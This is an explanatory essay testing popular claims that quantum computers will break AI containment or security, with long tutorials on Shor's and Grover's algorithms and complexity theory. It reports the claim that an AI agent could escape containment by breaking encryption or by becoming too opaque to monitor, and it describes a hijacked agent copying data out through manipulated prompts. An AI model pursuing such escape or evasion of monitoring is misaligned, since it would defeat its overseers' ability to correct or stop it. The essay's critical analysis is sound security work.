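# Does Quantum Computing Change the Threat Models for AI Containment and Security?

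## The claims about quantum computers and AI, and the terms needed to test them

A quantum computer calculates with the states of quantum systems, such as single atoms or small superconducting circuits, instead of ordinary bits. Small, error-prone ones exist today. Larger ones have interested security specialists since 1994, when the mathematician Peter Shor found an algorithm that would let them break much of the encryption on the internet. AI raises its own security problems. Developers have to protect their models from theft, and they also try to limit what the models themselves can access and do, which is called containment. Over the past few years, journalists, consultants and some academics have connected the two subjects, arguing that quantum computers will undo the protections around AI, make AI suddenly far stronger, or both.

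### Four claims in one story

One article in SecurityWeek's *Cyber Insights 2026*, a trade-press survey of expert opinion, contains nearly all the main claims about quantum computers and AI. In it, Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general who heads the company Forward Edge-AI, predicts that "quantum acceleration will enable AI reasoning and learning to occur near-instantaneously". He says that once defence and financial systems run faster than people can audit or override them, "'containment' ceases to be a policy. It becomes a technical limitation." Kevin Townsend, who wrote the article, adds that quantum computers will crack today's public-key encryption and that AI may help them arrive sooner.

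*Quantum Event Horizon*, an undated community post on the EU-hosted site Futurium, makes bolder claims, though it does not state an EU position. It predicts that AI agents will become "quantum-AI agents within 3 to 5 years", able to break classical encryption, and warns of "the ultimate risk of machines taking over". *How to prevent quantum-A.I. hybrids from taking over the world* (Kop and Wadhwa, 2023) raises a similar fear in its headline, but the text mostly argues for ethical principles in quantum research and hardly discusses how a hybrid would take anything over.

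Four separate claims are tangled up here, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

The codebreaking claim is that a quantum computer will break the cryptography that protects AI systems and other digital systems. The attacker need not be an AI. It could be a government that uses a quantum computer to steal AI systems. *Forget the AI Armageddon*, a TechRadar article by an executive of the networking company Aviatrix, makes the more general argument that nearly all digital security assumes attackers have only ordinary computers, and that a mature quantum computer would make that assumption false.

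This claim is separate from a related fear, which Scribner (2026) reports in *How "post-quantum security" could protect us from an AI nightmare*, that AI could itself approach the codebreaking strength of a quantum computer. Scribner's example concerns post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and aims to resist quantum ones. An algorithm from the AI company Anthropic attacks the mathematics under two post-quantum standards faster than earlier methods did, though Anthropic says there are no real-world consequences so far. An attack of this kind is mathematics that AI discovered, so it is a reason to worry about cryptography whether or not anyone ever builds a large quantum computer.

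The capability claim is that quantum hardware will make AI far more powerful. *Quantum Computing & Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the trade body Cloud Security Alliance, argues that AI training needs more computing power than the best graphics chips can easily supply, and that quantum computers can meet this need through parallelism. It suggests that AI running on a quantum computer might act too fast for humans to keep up. Frank Leymann, a technology fellow at the software company WSO2, gives SecurityWeek a more specific reason, which is that a quantum computer has an exponentially large space for data, so models could be much more complex than is possible now. In the same article, John Bruggeman, a security officer at the firm CBTS, is unconvinced, saying that quantum machines suit only certain tasks and will not replace ordinary computers.

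The escape claim is that an AI system with access to a quantum computer will break out of its containment. The Futurium post describes two ways this could happen. The agent could break the encryption in its way, or it could become too hard to monitor, because observing a quantum system disturbs it and because the agent's internal states could be "non-local and computationally opaque". The two routes need different evidence. The first requires that cryptography is what contains the system and that the system can get time on a large enough quantum computer. The second requires that much of the AI's own computation runs on quantum hardware, so it depends on the capability claim.

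The feedback claim is that AI will bring large quantum computers closer, and there is already some evidence for it. Ostrovsky (2026), in *AI Helped Spark a Quantum Breakthrough. The World 'Is Not Prepared'*, reports on a design from the startup Oratomic that would shrink the machine needed for codebreaking. The researchers say AI was "instrumental" in developing it. One of them, Robert Huang, had key algorithms that performed about 1,000 times too badly to be useful. They improved greatly after Huang tried a tool in which language models propose variations and the best are kept for the next round. John Preskill, a senior member of the team, still describes humans as the main drivers of the work. The European Commission's draft Quantum Act lists AI-based calibration and error correction among its research priorities, according to *Emerging risks at the interface of artificial intelligence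 and quantum computing* (2026), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. If the feedback claim holds, quantum computers could affect AI security sooner, but not in any additional ways.

More careful authors already separate some of these claims. Wenting He's *Entangled Frontiers* (2026), a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, has one chapter on what AI does for quantum technology and another on what quantum technology might do for AI. *Cybersecurity in the Era of Quantum Computing and Advanced AI*, a conference paper, treats quantum codebreaking and AI-driven cyber operations as two related areas of risk. The separation matters because evidence for one claim may not support another. For example, a quantum computer that factors large numbers might be useless for training a language model.

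### Threat models, and the difference between breaking in and getting out

Judging a security claim requires knowing who is attacking what. Security engineers set this out in a threat model, a statement of what they are protecting and from whom, what the attacker can do, and which defences they rely on.

Suppose a developer protects its model weights using a threat model in which the attacker is a criminal gang. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. The gang can send convincing emails to staff, buy stolen passwords and record traffic that crosses the public internet, but it cannot walk into the data centre or break modern encryption. Against this gang, the developer relies on encrypted files, hardware login keys for the few employees who have access, and an alarm that goes off when an unusual volume of data leaves the network.

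If the attacker is a state with a large quantum computer instead of the gang, the entry on what the attacker can do about encryption changes, and the developer has to check which defences depended on the old entry. The alarm did not, but some of the encryption may have. The login keys may have too, because such devices commonly prove who is holding them with a digital signature, which is also cryptography.

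An attacker may not need a quantum computer. Rob Hughes, the security chief at the company RSA, gave SecurityWeek the example of the criminal group Scattered Spider, which persuaded an IT help desk to disable or reset login credentials and then launched a ransomware attack that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The group did not have to break any encryption. A threat model that assumed attackers could not break encryption, but omitted that they could phone the help desk, would have been correct about quantum computers but no help against this attack.

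The threat model should also account for time, because an attacker can record encrypted data today and wait until it becomes readable, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". For such data, the consultant's guide *Quantum Computing for Cybersecurity Professionals* (2026) says the defender's deadline is set by the lifetime of the data "rather than by anyone's prediction" of when a quantum computer able to decrypt it will exist.

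In all of these cases an outsider is trying to get in. The TechRadar op-ed describes traditional security in the same way, as a perimeter with trusted systems inside and threats outside. With containment, by contrast, the developer wants to limit the actions of an AI system that already runs on the developer's own machines, often with permission to execute programs and use tools. Containment is the set of measures that limit what the system can reach or do, such as isolated machines, restricted network access, permissions and monitoring. The developer is protecting whatever lies beyond those measures, as well as the ability to correct the system or switch it off.

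Model weights can appear in both threat models, since a thief can copy them and an AI system could in principle send a copy of itself elsewhere. Some cases combine the two threats. The op-ed describes an outsider who takes over an AI agent through stolen credentials or manipulated prompts. The agent then uses its own access to copy data across cloud services before a human analyst has looked at the first alert.

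Popular accounts use the word "containment" loosely, which blurs separate problems. When Coffman says that containment becomes a technical limitation, the claim is about people's power to halt fast automated systems across a whole country. Keeping one AI system from leaving one isolated machine is a different problem with different defences.

### What cryptography does when a browser opens a website

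Cryptography has two main uses. Encryption keeps a message secret from anyone without the right key. A digital signature shows who produced a message and that nobody has altered it since. A signed message can be readable by everyone, as a software update usually is, but the signature lets a computer reject a forged one.

Cryptographic methods also fall into two main families. In symmetric cryptography, both sides share one secret key, which is used to both encrypt and decrypt. The standard is AES, which is fast and suits large amounts of data. But two computers that have never communicated before need a way to agree on a secret key when anyone might be listening. Public-key cryptography solves this problem. Each party has a public key that it gives to everyone and a private key that it keeps. The two keys are mathematically related, and security depends on how hard it is to work out the private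 key from the public one. RSA and elliptic curves are the main older kinds of public-key cryptography.

In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that lets two strangers agree on a secret while communicating in the open. In a toy example, Alice and Bob publicly agree on the numbers 23 and 5. Alice picks a secret exponent, 4, and raises 5 to that power to get 625. She divides by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 4. Bob picks the secret exponent 3, gets 125, and sends the remainder, 10. Alice then raises Bob's 10 to the fourth power, and Bob raises Alice's 4 to the third. When they divide by 23, both get a remainder of 18, which neither has sent. An eavesdropper who has seen 23, 5, 4 and 10 must find one of the secret exponents, a task known as the discrete logarithm problem. A minute of trial and error is enough with numbers this small, but there is no publicly known way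 for ordinary computers to do it in any practical time when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. RSA similarly relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number into primes. Shor's algorithm solves both problems, which is why Schneier (2022), in *NIST's Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards Competition*, names RSA and Diffie-Hellman as the methods that a working quantum computer could break.

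A browser that connects to a website uses all of these tools within a fraction of a second:

1. The browser and the site exchange public values, much as Alice and Bob did, and each computes the same shared secret.
2. The site sends a certificate, a short document stating that a certain public key belongs to a certain web address. An organisation that the browser already trusts has signed it.
3. The site signs a record of the conversation so far with the matching private key. The browser checks both signatures. If they hold, it is talking to the real site and not to someone in between.
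4. Both sides turn the shared secret into symmetric keys, and from then on they encrypt everything, the page and the password alike, with AES or a similar cipher.

A claim that quantum computers "break encryption" needs to specify which of these steps they break, because the consequences differ. An attacker who can undo the key exchange in step 1 can read the conversation, even if it was recorded years earlier. An attacker who can forge the signatures in steps 2 and 3 can impersonate the site, but only in conversations that happen after the forgery becomes possible; forging a signature in 2040 does not reveal what somebody typed in 2026. An attacker who could break the symmetric cipher in step 4 could read the conversation without breaking any of the other steps.

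### Qubits, interference and measurement

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, is in Schneier's words "neither 0 nor 1, but something much more complicated". A qubit has two numbers, called amplitudes, one for the possibility that it is 0 and one for the possibility that it is 1. Physicists use "superposition" to mean having both at once. Amplitudes are complex numbers and can be negative. When someone measures the qubit, the result is either 0 or 1, and the probability of each is the squared size of its amplitude. The measurement also destroys the superposition, so the original state cannot be measured again.

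Each added qubit doubles the number of amplitudes needed to describe the system. Two qubits need four amplitudes, for 00, 01, 10 and 11. As an essay published by PBS notes, n qubits need 2ⁿ amplitudes, so 300 qubits need more amplitudes than the visible universe has atoms.

It is easy to put a quantum computer into an equal superposition of every possible key, but as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?*, measuring it returns only one outcome. That outcome is a random key, which could have been picked without the machine. Many popular accounts get this wrong. In *Why Quantum Computing Is Even More Dangerous Than Artificial Intelligence*, Wadhwa and Kop reason that qubits hold all combinations "at the same instant" and that a quantum computer might therefore "crack encryptions by brute force almost instantaneously".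 Aaronson calls this kind of reasoning the fundamental misstep of quantum popularisation.

Interference makes quantum computers useful. Because amplitudes can be negative, two contributions to the same outcome can cancel, which probabilities never do. A single qubit can show this. If the qubit starts at 0, a basic operation called a Hadamard gate gives 0 and 1 an amplitude of 1/√2 each. Measuring the qubit at this point would give 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the gate is applied again before any measurement, it treats 0 as before but turns 1 into 1/√2 for 0 and −1/√2 for 1. The contributions to outcome 0 are then ½ and ½, which add up to 1, while those to outcome 1 are ½ and −½, which cancel. The qubit is now certain to read 0, whereas tossing a coin a second time would still give a random result.

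An algorithm that goes back to the physicist David Deutsch uses this cancellation. Suppose a function f takes 0 or 1 and returns 0 or 1, and the question is whether f(0) and f(1) are equal. An ordinary program has to evaluate f twice. The quantum program evaluates it once, between the two Hadamard gates, in a form that flips the sign of an input's amplitude whenever f of that input is 1. If the two values are equal, the contributions to outcome 1 cancel and measuring the qubit gives 0. If they differ, the contributions to outcome 0 cancel and the measurement gives 1. The result shows only whether f(0) and f(1) are equal, not what they are, because a single bit cannot hold both values.

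Larger algorithms follow the same principle. The designer must arrange the steps so that contributions to wrong answers cancel and contributions to the right one reinforce each other, without knowing the right answer in advance. Shor did this for factoring by using a hidden regularity in the problem. Grover's 1996 algorithm achieves a weaker version for searches with no such regularity. The Cloud Security Alliance paper explains interference correctly and states that a quantum computer does not perform each step faster than an ordinary one. But when it later discusses AI, it refers to the "sheer speed" of quantum computers, which overlooks their dependence on interference.

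### Physical qubits, logical qubits and the cost of correcting errors

All of this assumes qubits that keep their amplitudes intact, which real qubits do poorly. Stray heat, nearby electric fields and anything else that picks up information about a qubit act like an accidental measurement, an effect called decoherence. Operations on qubits also introduce errors. Wenting He puts the error rate for operations on pairs of qubits at roughly 0.1 to 1.0 percent in today's most advanced superconducting processors, and the rate needed for useful work in chemistry and materials science at about 0.0001 percent. Even at 0.1 percent, a calculation of 10,000 such operations has about one chance in 22,000 of finishing without an error, if errors occur independently.

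Ordinary computers can correct errors by keeping copies of data and taking a majority vote. Quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state, and measuring a qubit to check for errors destroys the information it held. Quantum error correction, which researchers developed in the mid-1990s, avoids both problems by spreading the state of one reliable logical qubit over many error-prone physical qubits in the hardware. The machine measures only comparisons among groups of physical qubits, such as whether two agree. These comparisons show where an error has probably occurred without revealing the state of the logical qubit.

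The method requires many physical qubits for each logical qubit. It also requires repeated checks throughout the calculation, with an ordinary computer interpreting the results fast enough to keep up. The checks are themselves imperfect operations that introduce errors, so the method helps only when the hardware is good enough for it to remove errors faster than it adds them. Better hardware and better codes both reduce the overhead.

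Estimates of how many physical qubits are needed for each logical qubit vary widely. In 2021, Aaronson estimated dozens to thousands. Ostrovsky gives 100 to 1,000 for machines that use atoms as qubits, so a processor with 1,000 physical qubits would have between one and ten logical qubits. The Oratomic design would need only three atoms per logical qubit. Jeff Thompson, a Princeton physicist who runs a competing company, calls many of the design's assumptions "untested" and says shrinking the machine is "very easy" for anyone who assumes better qubits.

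## What quantum computers can and cannot speed up

Even with perfect qubits, a quantum computer would be much faster than an ordinary one only on certain problems. The gain depends on whether the problem has a pattern that interference can pick out. Factoring has one, which is why Shor's algorithm makes an otherwise infeasible calculation feasible. Guessing a random key has no known pattern of this kind, so an attacker is left with Grover's algorithm, which saves many steps but far too few to make the search practical. In the browser connection described earlier, Shor's algorithm threatens the key exchange and signatures in steps 1 to 3, while the AES encryption in step 4 is exposed only to Grover's.

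### Shor's algorithm and the repeating pattern in factoring

To factor 15, for example, we can start with a smaller number that shares no factor with it, such as 7. Dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves the remainders 7, 4, 13 and 1, which repeat forever in that order. The length of this repeating pattern, four, is called its period.

The factors of 15 can be calculated from the period. Since 7⁴ leaves a remainder of 1, 7⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15. It is also the product of 7² − 1 and 7² + 1, or 48 and 50. Neither is a multiple of 15, so each must share a factor with it. The largest number that divides both 15 and 48 is 3, and the largest that divides both 15 and 50 is 5. An ordinary computer can find such common divisors quickly even when the numbers are enormous. Some starting numbers fail. With 14, the period is two, and the same step produces 13 and 15, which yield neither 3 nor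 5. But when the target is a product of two different odd primes, as in an RSA key, at least half of the possible starting numbers work.

None of this needs a quantum computer except finding the period. For 15 anyone can read it off the list. For an RSA number of 617 digits, the list can run for a number of steps that itself has hundreds of digits before it repeats. Shor's algorithm finds the period without writing out the list:

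1. The machine puts one group of qubits into an equal superposition of exponents, here 0 to 15.
2. It computes the remainder for every exponent in the superposition and stores it in a second group of qubits.
3. It measures the second group. If the result is 4, the first group is left in a superposition of the exponents that lead to 4, which are 2, 6, 10 and 14.
4. It applies an operation called the quantum Fourier transform to the first group, and measures it.

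After step 3, the period is the gap between the exponents 2, 6, 10 and 14, but a measurement at that point would return just one of the four at random. A second run would probably start from a different remainder, so the results could not be compared. The Fourier transform removes the dependence on the starting point. It gives every outcome from 0 to 15 a contribution from each of the four exponents, and these contributions behave like clock hands that can point in any direction. For outcome 1, each hand is a quarter turn ahead of the one before, so the four point in different directions and cancel. For outcome 4, each hand is a full turn ahead, so they line up and add. The contributions cancel for every outcome except 0, 4, 8 and 12, so a measurement can return only one of those.

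If the machine outputs 4, the fraction is 4/16, or 1/4, and its denominator, 4, is the period. An output of 12 gives 3/4, which has the same denominator. An output of 8 gives 1/2, which suggests a period of 2, but 7² leaves a remainder of 4 rather than 1, so the user has to run the machine again. An output of 0 also requires another run. With larger numbers the fraction is only approximate, but ordinary arithmetic can still recover the period from it.

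The same method also solves the discrete logarithm problem, which protected Alice and Bob's shared secret, by finding a pattern that runs over two exponents at once. This includes the elliptic-curve version of the problem. Longer keys are a poor defence because the work in the standard version of Shor's algorithm grows roughly as the cube of the key's length. Doubling the length of an RSA key therefore makes the attack only about eight times harder.

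This speedup depends on the remainders repeating. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence, makes the general point that most of the known dramatic quantum speedups rely on a promise that the input has a rare pattern.

### Grover's algorithm and blind search

To compare problems with and without a pattern, theorists treat each problem as a sealed box and count how many times a computer has to consult it. They call each consultation a query.

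In the Bernstein–Vazirani problem, a highly structured black box holds a secret string of n bits. Given an input string, it returns whether the input has an odd or even number of 1s in the positions where the secret has 1s. An ordinary computer needs n queries to find the secret, since each answer is one bit and the secret has n. A quantum computer needs only one query, as the textbook *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) explains.

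In a blind search, only one of N candidates is correct, and a wrong guess gives no information about where to look next. Trying random keys against an encrypted file is close to this. An ordinary computer needs about N/2 checks on average, while Grover's algorithm needs about (π/4)√N, or roughly 0.79√N.

A search over four candidates, one of them right, shows how Grover's algorithm works. The quantum computer starts with an amplitude of ½ on each candidate. One query flips the sign of the right candidate's amplitude to −½, which brings the average of the four down to ¼. The computer then reflects every amplitude about that average, so an amplitude above ¼ moves to the same distance below it, and vice versa. The three wrong candidates drop from ½ to 0, and the right one rises from −½ to 1. A measurement is then certain to return the right candidate after a single query, whereas an ordinary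 computer might need three.

The more candidates there are, the less each round raises the amplitude of the right one. If N is a million, every amplitude starts at 1/1,000. The first round raises the right one to about 3/1,000, the second raises it to about 5/1,000, and it continues to grow at the same pace until it nears 1. Since probability is the square of amplitude, the chance of success at first grows with the square of the number of looks. After 100 looks it is about 4 percent, against 0.01 percent for an ordinary computer. After 785 it is almost 100 percent. The amplitude then shrinks with further rounds, and after another 785 looks the machine has almost no chance of returning the right answer.

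Cutting a search from half a million looks to 785 would be a dramatic saving for some purposes. But when the number of possibilities is astronomically large, even its square root is usually far too many to check.

### Why no quantum algorithm can beat the square root

No quantum algorithm can beat Grover's at blind search by more than a constant factor. *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues, 1996) proved that every quantum algorithm for this task needs a number of looks at least proportional to √N.

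The proof compares a box that rejects every candidate with a box that accepts only one, y. Any algorithm that can find y must end up in a noticeably different state depending on which box it was given, so its speed is limited by how quickly the two states can diverge.

The boxes respond differently only to the part of the superposition that is testing y, so one look can separate the states by at most about twice the amplitude on y. The squared amplitudes of all N candidates add up to at most 1, which leaves about 1/√N for a typical candidate. The algorithm can give some candidates more amplitude than others, but y is unknown, so it will do worse whenever y is one of the candidates given less. The steps between looks cannot increase the separation, because quantum operations preserve the distance between two states. After T looks the states are at most about 2T/√N apart, so T has to be somewhere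 near √N for the difference to be noticeable.

The same argument shows where the quantum advantage comes from. An ordinary computer that guesses at random has a probability of 1/N of testing y at each look, and these probabilities add up over successive looks. A quantum computer adds up amplitudes instead, and an amplitude of 1/√N is much larger than a probability of 1/N. No quantum algorithm can gain more than this on the search.

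Bennett and colleagues proved this lower bound before Grover found the algorithm that reaches it, according to the short history in *An information-theoretic analysis of Grover's algorithm*. Zalka's *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* then closed the remaining gap by proving that, for any number of looks up to about (π/4)√N, no other method has a higher chance of success. Later research has therefore had to turn to related problems. *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm* (2026), for example, studies how to find only the block of the database that contains the item, which takes somewhat fewer looks. The paper also reports that a straightforward attempt to build a faster parallel search from this does not beat known schemes.

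The theorem applies only to attacks that treat the cipher as a black box, testing inputs and observing outputs without using its internal structure. It does not rule out faster attacks that exploit a pattern in how the cipher works.

### Searching for an AES-128 key

AES-128 uses a 128-bit key, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If an attacker has a few blocks of encrypted data and the matching unencrypted data, Grover's algorithm can find the key in about (π/4) × 2⁶⁴ steps, or 1.4 × 10¹⁹. The steps must run one after another, so at one microsecond per step the search takes about 460,000 years.

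An attacker with ordinary computers can speed up a key search by adding more of them. A thousand computers, each searching its own share of the keys, finish a thousand times sooner than one. Quantum search gains much less from extra machines. If k quantum computers split N keys, each has N/k to search and needs time proportional to √(N/k), so the search is only √k times faster. A tenfold speedup takes a hundred machines, and a thousandfold speedup takes a million.

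Splitting a quantum search into many short runs loses most of the speedup, because the chance of success builds up over a long, unbroken run. In a search among a million candidates, a run of 78 steps is a tenth of the full length but succeeds only about 2.5 percent of the time. Zalka proved that no way of dividing the work is better than giving each machine its own part of the search space.

To find one AES-128 key within a year, the attacker therefore needs a 460,000-fold speedup. The number of machines required is the square of the speedup, so the attack would take about 200 billion quantum computers, or around 25 for every person alive, all running for a year without an uncorrected error.

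One microsecond per step is also a very generous assumption. Each step of Grover's algorithm includes running the whole AES calculation on a superposition of keys. A 2016 estimate, which Jaques (2024) discussed in a conference talk, puts the full attack at 2⁸⁶ basic operations (gates) on 2,953 qubits. Dividing by the number of steps gives about five million gates per step. Since 2,953 qubits can take part in at most 2,953 gates at once, each step needs at least 1,800 successive rounds of gates. Fitting these into a microsecond would leave about half a nanosecond per round, but superconducting processors take roughly a microsecond for a single cycle of error checks. At one microsecond per round, the search on one machine would take more than 800 million years. More efficient circuits would shorten the search, but the improvement would have to be enormous to matter.

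Jaques used the same estimate to show how a sensible person could wrongly conclude that AES-128 is nearly broken. A machine with 2,953 qubits sounds about a year away, and the Bitcoin network, at about 2⁶⁹ hashes a second, would compute 2⁸⁶ hashes in 36 hours. But the estimate refers to logical qubits, which are far scarcer than the physical qubits in press releases. The Bitcoin network also reaches its total by running a huge number of chips in parallel, and Grover's algorithm makes poor use of parallel hardware.

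Valsorda, in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, rejects the common rule that quantum computers "halve" the security of a symmetric key, making AES-128 as weak as a 64-bit key. A 64-bit key is weak because an attacker can spread 2⁶⁴ quick tests over many ordinary processors. A Grover search for a 128-bit key also takes about 2⁶⁴ steps, but they are slow and run in sequence. Valsorda worries that the rule diverts effort from replacing the public-key methods that Shor's algorithm breaks. The Quantum Insider's *Cryptologist Finds AES-128 Likely Safe From Quantum Attack* (2026) summarises the practical conclusion that symmetric encryption needs no immediate change.

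### How error correction can use up a square-root gain

AES is an extreme case, and a square-root speedup might still help with smaller searches, such as scheduling or optimisation problems. This depends on how slow each quantum step is. Error correction makes every logical operation take many physical ones, so each step is much slower than on a classical computer, and a quantum computer finishes sooner only if it needs few enough steps to make up the difference.

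In a hypothetical but plausible case, an ordinary processor tests one candidate every nanosecond, while a quantum computer takes a millisecond because each test involves 100 logical operations in a row at 10 microseconds each. Each quantum step is then a million times slower, but searching N candidates takes only about √N steps. Both machines take about 17 minutes when √N is a million, so N is 10¹², and the quantum computer is faster for any larger search.

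But nobody would run such a search on one processing unit, and a few hundred graphics chips contain about a million. Against a million units, the quantum computer breaks even at N = 10²⁴, where both it and the chips need 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years. It would be faster only on searches that take longer than that, which is too long to be useful.

Researchers have made this comparison with detailed hardware models. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush et al., 2021) estimates running times with the surface code, the best-studied method of error correction. It concludes that quadratic (square-root) speedups will not give early error-corrected machines an advantage unless error correction improves significantly, even if logical operations become more than ten times faster. *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) compares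 a single graphics chip with a hypothetical quantum computer that has 10,000 logical qubits, much better than any machine that existed at the time. It also concludes that practical advantage requires more than a quadratic speedup, and that the problems must involve little data.

If the quantum computer needed only the fourth root of the number of steps an ordinary computer needs, the break-even point in the example above would fall from 32 years to 10 seconds. Babbush and colleagues found that such fourth-power speedups look much more practical. Shor's algorithm provides an even larger speedup, so error correction slows it down but does not cancel its advantage.

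New hardware proposals such as Oratomic's promise far fewer physical qubits per logical qubit. A smaller machine that runs at the same speed would not reach the break-even point for quadratic speedups any sooner, because that point depends on how long each logical step takes. Cheaper machines would let a buyer run more of them, but k machines give a gain of only √k. A large reduction in the time per logical operation would help substantially, and no theorem rules one out.

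### Which of these limits are theorems

Better engineering could overturn the argument about error correction, which is an estimate, but not the square-root limit, which is a theorem. Other claims about the limits of computing are conjectures that most specialists believe but cannot prove, and there have been notable developments on these in 2026.

| Statement | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|
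| A blind search of N candidates takes a quantum computer about √N looks | Theorem |
| Sharing a blind search among k quantum computers makes it only about √k times faster | Theorem |
| On yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer cannot get by with exponentially fewer looks | Theorem since November 2026 |
| Ordinary computers cannot factor large numbers efficiently | Conjecture |
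| Quantum computers cannot solve NP-complete problems efficiently | Conjecture |
| Ordinary computers need exponential time for the logic problem 3-SAT | False, since a refutation in October 2026 |

All three theorems count how many times an algorithm looks into a sealed box. Limits on total running time are much harder to prove, and nobody has proved that quantum computers are faster than ordinary ones by that measure. The reason, as Bennett and colleagues point out, is that an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one with a modest amount of memory, given unlimited time. A proof that quantum computers are fundamentally faster would therefore also prove that some problems need modest memory but a great deal of time, which is a famous open question. Shor's algorithm factors numbers efficiently, and decades of failed attempts suggest that no ordinary algorithm can, though nobody has proved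 it. Cryptography relied on that unproven assumption long before anyone worried about quantum computers.

### Typical inputs and the Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

In 2009, Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis went beyond particular problems such as blind search and factoring. They asked whether a quantum computer could ever answer a yes-or-no question about a long random string of 0s and 1s with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs. They conjectured a statement about polynomials that, if true, would mean it cannot.

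An earlier result showed that when a quantum computer takes T looks at a string, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the string's bits. An ordinary computer that could estimate the polynomial's value from a few bits could therefore replace the quantum computer. The conjecture was that every such polynomial whose value varies much from string to string has at least one bit with substantial influence, meaning that flipping it changes the value considerably on average.

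PSI illustrates this with a polynomial in four bits, 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃. An ordinary computer reads x₄ first, because flipping it changes the value the most, by 0.5. If x₄ is 1, the value lies between 0.6 and 0.9, and if it is 0, between 0.1 and 0.4. The computer then reads the most influential remaining bit, and continues until the unread bits barely affect the value. The conjecture implies that this process ends quickly for most strings, however long they are.

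On 6 November 2026, Physical Superintelligence announced a proof that its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had found on the third day of a run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. The proof implies that if a quantum computer looks at a string T times to produce an answer, an ordinary computer can predict that answer on all but a small fraction of strings, using a number of looks that grows at most as a fixed power of T.

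The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture rules out a kind of quantum speedup that most specialists already doubted. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, rejected the computer scientist Pedro Domingos's claim on social media that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". The theorem does not affect Shor's algorithm, whose input repeats and so is not random, or simulations of physics and chemistry, which generally do not work through a sealed box. Even for random inputs, the theorem holds only for yes-or-no questions. In 2022, Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found a search problem on random data, with many valid solutions, for which a quantum computer does have an exponential advantage.

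A "typical" string here also means one made by tossing coins, which is very different from photographs, texts or financial records, so the theorem does not settle how quantum computers would perform on real data. It does make it harder to believe that quantum hardware speeds up everything by default, because answering a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the input requires the input to have some special feature.

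### NP-complete problems

Many of the hardest scheduling, routing and design problems, which popular accounts often promise quantum computers will solve, are NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one, and an efficient method for any NP-complete problem would give one for all of them. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a list of 300 names is quick, but no known method of finding the list is significantly faster than trying every group of 300 users.

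Most specialists believe that quantum computers cannot solve NP-complete problems efficiently either. Factoring is not a counterexample, because although its solutions are also easy to check, there is no evidence that it is NP-complete, and most researchers think it is not. The blind-search theorem supports this belief but does not prove it, as Bennett and colleagues emphasised. It shows that a quantum algorithm cannot solve these problems efficiently if it only tests solutions in superposition. An algorithm that also used the details of a particular problem, such as the constraints in a schedule, might do better.

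A proof of the belief that quantum computers cannot solve NP-complete problems efficiently is probably far off. Any ordinary algorithm also runs on a quantum computer, so such a proof would show that ordinary computers cannot solve these problems efficiently either. That would settle the P versus NP question, which remained open on 3 December 2026. Fortnow expects that no efficient algorithm exists, but does not expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine". One reader replied that such confidence is hard to justify because AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematical research in months. Given the year's other results, that objection is fair, at least about the timing.

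### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changed

One of those results directly concerned 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem. Its input is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables. Each condition is satisfied if at least one of three things holds, for example that x is true, y is false or z is true. The problem is to determine whether some assignment satisfies every condition. Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, was that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth. Better methods might reduce the exponent from n to n/2 or n/100, but it would always remain some fixed fraction of n.

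On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that this is false, along with a version checked in Lean. The new algorithm's exponent grows roughly as n × log log n / √(log n), which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic published a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model discovered.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis removed a conjectured limit on ordinary computers. Many other results assumed the hypothesis and have lost that support, although they may still be true, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The 3-SAT algorithm behind the refutation is still much too slow to settle P versus NP. It also gives no improvement for other well-known NP-complete problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT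 adds so many variables that the gain disappears.

The blind-search theorem is unaffected, because it never depended on the hypothesis. The new algorithm exploits how the conditions in the formula fit together, and a blind search has no conditions to exploit. Grover's algorithm, applied to 3-SAT, does not use this structure and needs about 2 to the power of n/2 steps, so for large enough n an ordinary computer running the new algorithm would overtake a quantum computer running Grover's.

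"Large enough" here means far larger than any problem that arises in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using OpenAI's own parameters, that the faster of the algorithm's two versions does nothing cleverer than try every assignment when there are fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. By comparison, the visible universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version will ever beat the solvers that engineers already use for such problems.

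An attacker could write the search for an AES-128 key as a 3-SAT formula, since the cipher's steps are public. The formula would have thousands of variables, and at that size OpenAI's algorithm would try every assignment.

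## Whether quantum hardware would make AI systems more capable

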